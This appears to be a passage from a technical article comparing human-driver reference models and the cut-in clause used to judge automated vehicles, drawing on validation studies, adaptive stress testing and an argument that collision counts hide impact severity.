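Waymo's model represents an unimpaired driver who always watches the conflict. Wang and colleagues describe a response time that depends on how surprising the situation is, followed by braking force that rises steadily to a maximum. The simulated driver can also steer, so it may avoid some collisions that a braking-only model would classify as unpreventable. Waymo used a model of this kind in the dispute over the Santa Monica crash.

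### One cut-in under four rules

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a motorway. A car ahead in the next lane is travelling at 20 m/s and starts to move sideways towards the self-driving car's lane at 1 m/s. The lanes are 3.5 m wide and both cars are 1.8 m wide, so the other car enters the self-driving car's path after 1.7 s.

A clause elsewhere in the regulation gives a separate requirement for cut-ins. Ciuffo, one of the fuzzy model's developers, set it out in a 2020 presentation. Once the other vehicle is 30 cm inside the lane, the car must avoid a collision if

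time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6) + 0.35 s

with the speed in m/s. This amounts to reacting in 0.35 s and then braking at 6 m/s².

For RSS, the example assumes a response time of 0.5 s, braking at 6 m/s² and a sideways safe distance of 1.3 m. The last column gives the shortest gap, measured when the other car starts to move across, at which each method avoids the collision:

| Method | Braking starts after | Strongest braking | Shortest gap |
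|---|---|---|---|
| Performance model 1 | 1.5 s | 7.6 m/s² | 24.7 m |
| Cut-in clause | 1.5 s | 6 m/s² | 23.3 m |
| Fuzzy safety model | 0.75 s | 6 m/s² | 18.2 m |
| RSS | 0.9 s | 6 m/s² | 17.3 m |

If the gap is 20 m, the collision is avoidable under the fuzzy model and RSS but unavoidable under model 1, whose driver hits the other car at a closing speed of about 30 km/h. The clause also doesn't require the self-driving car to avoid this collision. The models differ mainly in when a driver should notice the danger. Model 1's driver brakes harder than the drivers in the other models but still needs the longest gap.

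The RSS result also depends on using RSS as a simple braking rule. Under the full rules, the basic proper response only requires our car not to drift towards the other vehicle, because the sideways safe distance was the last to become too short. Unless our car had a legal evasive manoeuvre, it could hit the vehicle that cut in without being responsible for the collision. The full rules may therefore excuse a collision that the simple braking rule classifies as avoidable.

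### Do the models drive like careful people?

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both of the regulation's models on 38 real cut-ins from a US study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each case the driver had narrowly avoided a crash by braking. The researchers reconstructed both vehicles' movements from video, removed the driver's braking and let each model respond instead. If nobody had braked, 24 of the 38 cut-ins would have ended in a collision.

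Model 1 responded in 34 of the cases, typically half a second after the human driver, and it was later in 27 of them. It crashed in three cases where the real drivers had avoided a collision. In all three, the other vehicle moved across quickly, and the model's delay is the same however urgent the situation is. If the car in the example above moved across at 2 m/s, it would be in our car's path after 0.85 s, but model 1 would start braking only after about 1.3 s.

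The fuzzy model had no crashes and braked before the human driver in 28 of the 38 cases, typically by 0.7 s. In five cases it braked more than 2 s earlier, and in one it reacted to a vehicle two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues consider it too sensitive. If another driver drifts slightly within their lane and then suddenly cuts in, the model may avoid the collision only because it braked for the drift, which even a careful human might ignore. A regulator using the model would then call the collision preventable even if no human would have prevented it.

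The real drivers were probably not especially careful, since two thirds were under 35, compared with about a third of US licence holders. A model of a careful driver should therefore do at least as well as they did. But a human had avoided a crash in every case in the sample. The test could reveal crashes that a model has and people don't, but it couldn't show whether a model would avoid crashes that people have, so Olleja and colleagues want future tests to include real crashes. They also left out cases in which the driver steered, because neither model can steer.

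Model 1 looks like a poor standard for excusing a collision, because a manufacturer could use it to classify a crash as unpreventable even though ordinary drivers avoid similar crashes. The fuzzy model is more cautious, but a car built to match it might brake for harmless movements in the next lane, which could endanger the driver behind.

### How the test changes the ranking

de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, ran four such models on the same simulated cases. They took 362 cut-ins that drones had filmed on German motorways and simulated each one ten times, with the car starting between 0.2 and 2 s behind the other vehicle. They did the same for sudden braking. Their version of model 1 starts to respond 0.6 s after the time to collision falls below 2 s, which differs from the timing in the regulation.

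| Method | Collisions in 3,620 cut-ins | Cut-ins with under 1 s to collision | Collisions in 4,820 cases of sudden braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in clause | 349 | 2,249 | 2,202 |
| Performance model 1 | 538 | 457 | 1,303 |
| RSS | 266 | 157 | 6 |
| Fuzzy safety model | 387 | 205 | 15 |

The clause ranks above the fuzzy model in cut-ins if only collisions are counted, but a car that followed the clause came within a second of a collision in 62 per cent of cut-ins, about 11 times as often as with the fuzzy model. (Some collisions don't appear in the third column because the other vehicle hit the car from the side and was never in front of it.) The differences are largest when the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. The clause and model 1 don't account for its braking, so they respond too late, while RSS and the fuzzy model avoid almost every collision.

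The way engineers simplify a recorded event can also change how it ends in a test. The regulation describes a cut-in with a few numbers, such as constant speeds for both vehicles. De Gelder and Op den Camp compared simplified cases with the full recordings and found that some ended differently. When they treated the lane change as instantaneous, the car had less time to react, so many harmless cases looked critical. For sudden braking, a description like the regulation's missed many of the failures in the full recordings. The researchers recommend requiring manufacturers to justify the simplification as well as the result.

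### Searching for failures

A test based on recorded traffic mostly contains situations that the car handles well. *Adaptive stress testing* instead uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely ways in which the car can fail. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing:

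1. At each step, the search algorithm chooses how the pedestrian accelerates and how much error to add to the car's measurements of the pedestrian.
2. The algorithm loses points for each choice, and loses more for unlikely ones.
3. If the simulation ends without a collision, it loses a further 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian.
4. It repeats the simulation and gradually learns which choices lose the fewest points. These tend to lead to a collision without requiring anything very improbable.

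Many of the collisions the algorithm found were of little use to engineers. In one, the car braked hard and behaved properly at every step under the RSS rules, but the pedestrian still collided with its front corner. In another, the pedestrian walked into the side of the passing car. In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, all 25 failures it found involved a pedestrian coming too close to a car that had already stopped.

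Corso and colleagues first restricted the algorithm's search to collisions in which the car broke the RSS rules for part of the time. In one case it found, measurement errors made the car drive straight at a pedestrian without stopping. The researchers also rewarded the algorithm for finding failures unlike those it had already found. In the test with two cars, the 25 failures then included four in which a car came too close to a pedestrian because it braked too little, and six in which the second car followed the first too closely.

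Filtering by RSS makes sense for finding broken rules, but it also removes unavoidable collisions in which the car can still control how hard it hits someone. If the car braked at the minimum rate RSS requires, the filter would discard a collision at 29 km/h even if the car could have reduced the impact speed to 16 km/h. To find such cases, engineers could reward the algorithm for the difference between the harm the car causes and the least harm possible in the same situation.

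Adaptive stress testing finds failures, but it can't show that none are left or measure how often the ones it finds happen on real roads. The failures it ranks as most likely are most likely only under the engineers' assumptions about how pedestrians move and how sensors err. Evasive-manoeuvre studies described as covering every hazard have the same limitation, because they cover only the hazards the engineers listed.

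### Comparing rule-based and learned planners

A score on a common benchmark made up mostly of ordinary driving is a poor guide to how a system handles emergencies. ReCogDrive scored well in ordinary driving but made almost no safe plans when a pedestrian appeared ahead. TransFuser v6 did much worse on Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes than on Bench2Drive.

A fair comparison also has to give each planner the same information. Rule-based planners need the positions and speeds of other road users, which a simulator can supply exactly. An end-to-end model usually works from camera images. Cercola and colleagues' correction to Alpamayo's trajectories, for example, was much more reliable with exact positions than with positions estimated from images. If a rule-based planner with exact positions beats a learned model with cameras, the difference may come from perception instead of planning.

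Hand-written rules have clearer advantages for reference models. Wang and colleagues point out that recordings of crashes and near-crashes are too scarce to train a good model of how people respond in them. Manufacturers and courts also need to understand the standard that vehicles have to meet. A learned model might imitate real drivers more closely, but it would be hard to use to argue whether a particular collision was avoidable.

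### What collision counts hide

The reference models were not designed for pedestrians, and they set a very low standard when applied to the pedestrian at 15 m. The car reaches the pedestrian in 1.1 s, so a driver who takes 1.15 s to start braking, as in model 1, hits the pedestrian at the full 50 km/h. With the fuzzy model's delay of 0.75 s and braking of up to 6 m/s², the impact is at about 47 km/h. The collision would count as unavoidable under both models. A self-driving car that hit the pedestrian at 40 km/h would do better than either model, even though it could have slowed to 16 km/h.

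According to Olleja and colleagues, the regulation's broader general requirement is that an automated car perform at least as well as a competent and careful driver who "could minimize the risks". That could include reducing the speed of an unavoidable impact, but sorting cases into preventable and unpreventable doesn't measure impact speed.

Leaving unavoidable cases out of the score can give the more dangerous planner a better result. Suppose two planners each face 100 emergencies, 40 of them unavoidable. Planner X brakes hard, so all its impacts are at 16 km/h. Planner Y avoids slightly more collisions but doesn't brake once it predicts that a collision is certain, so all its impacts are at 50 km/h. As in the earlier invented figures, the chance of serious injury is 5 per cent at 16 km/h and 50 per cent at 50 km/h.

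| | Planner X | Planner Y |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions in the 60 avoidable cases | 5 | 2 |
| Collisions in the 40 unavoidable cases | 40 | 40 |
| Expected serious injuries | 2.25 | 21 |

Y has 42 collisions in total and the other system has 45. If the test leaves out the unavoidable cases, the counts are 2 and 5, which makes Y's advantage look much bigger, even though Y injures about nine times as many people.

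A better score would subtract the least harm that was possible in each case. If the best possible response in each of the 40 unavoidable cases still led to an impact at 16 km/h, those cases account for two serious injuries that no planner could have prevented. Subtracting them leaves 0.25 serious injuries for X and 19 for Y. This score doesn't penalize a planner for unavoidable harm, but it still reflects how the car behaved in unavoidable collisions.

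Such a score should list pedestrians, cyclists and the occupants of each vehicle separately, because a lower total can hide a shift of harm towards people outside the car. It also needs an estimate of the least possible harm, which depends on how much information the car is assumed to have. An optimiser that is given the oncoming driver's actual path, like the one Yan and colleagues used, will sometimes choose a swerve that no careful planner would have risked without that information. For options A and B, engineers should therefore compare the car's choice with the best one given what its sensors could detect at the time, and report the comparison with hindsight separately.
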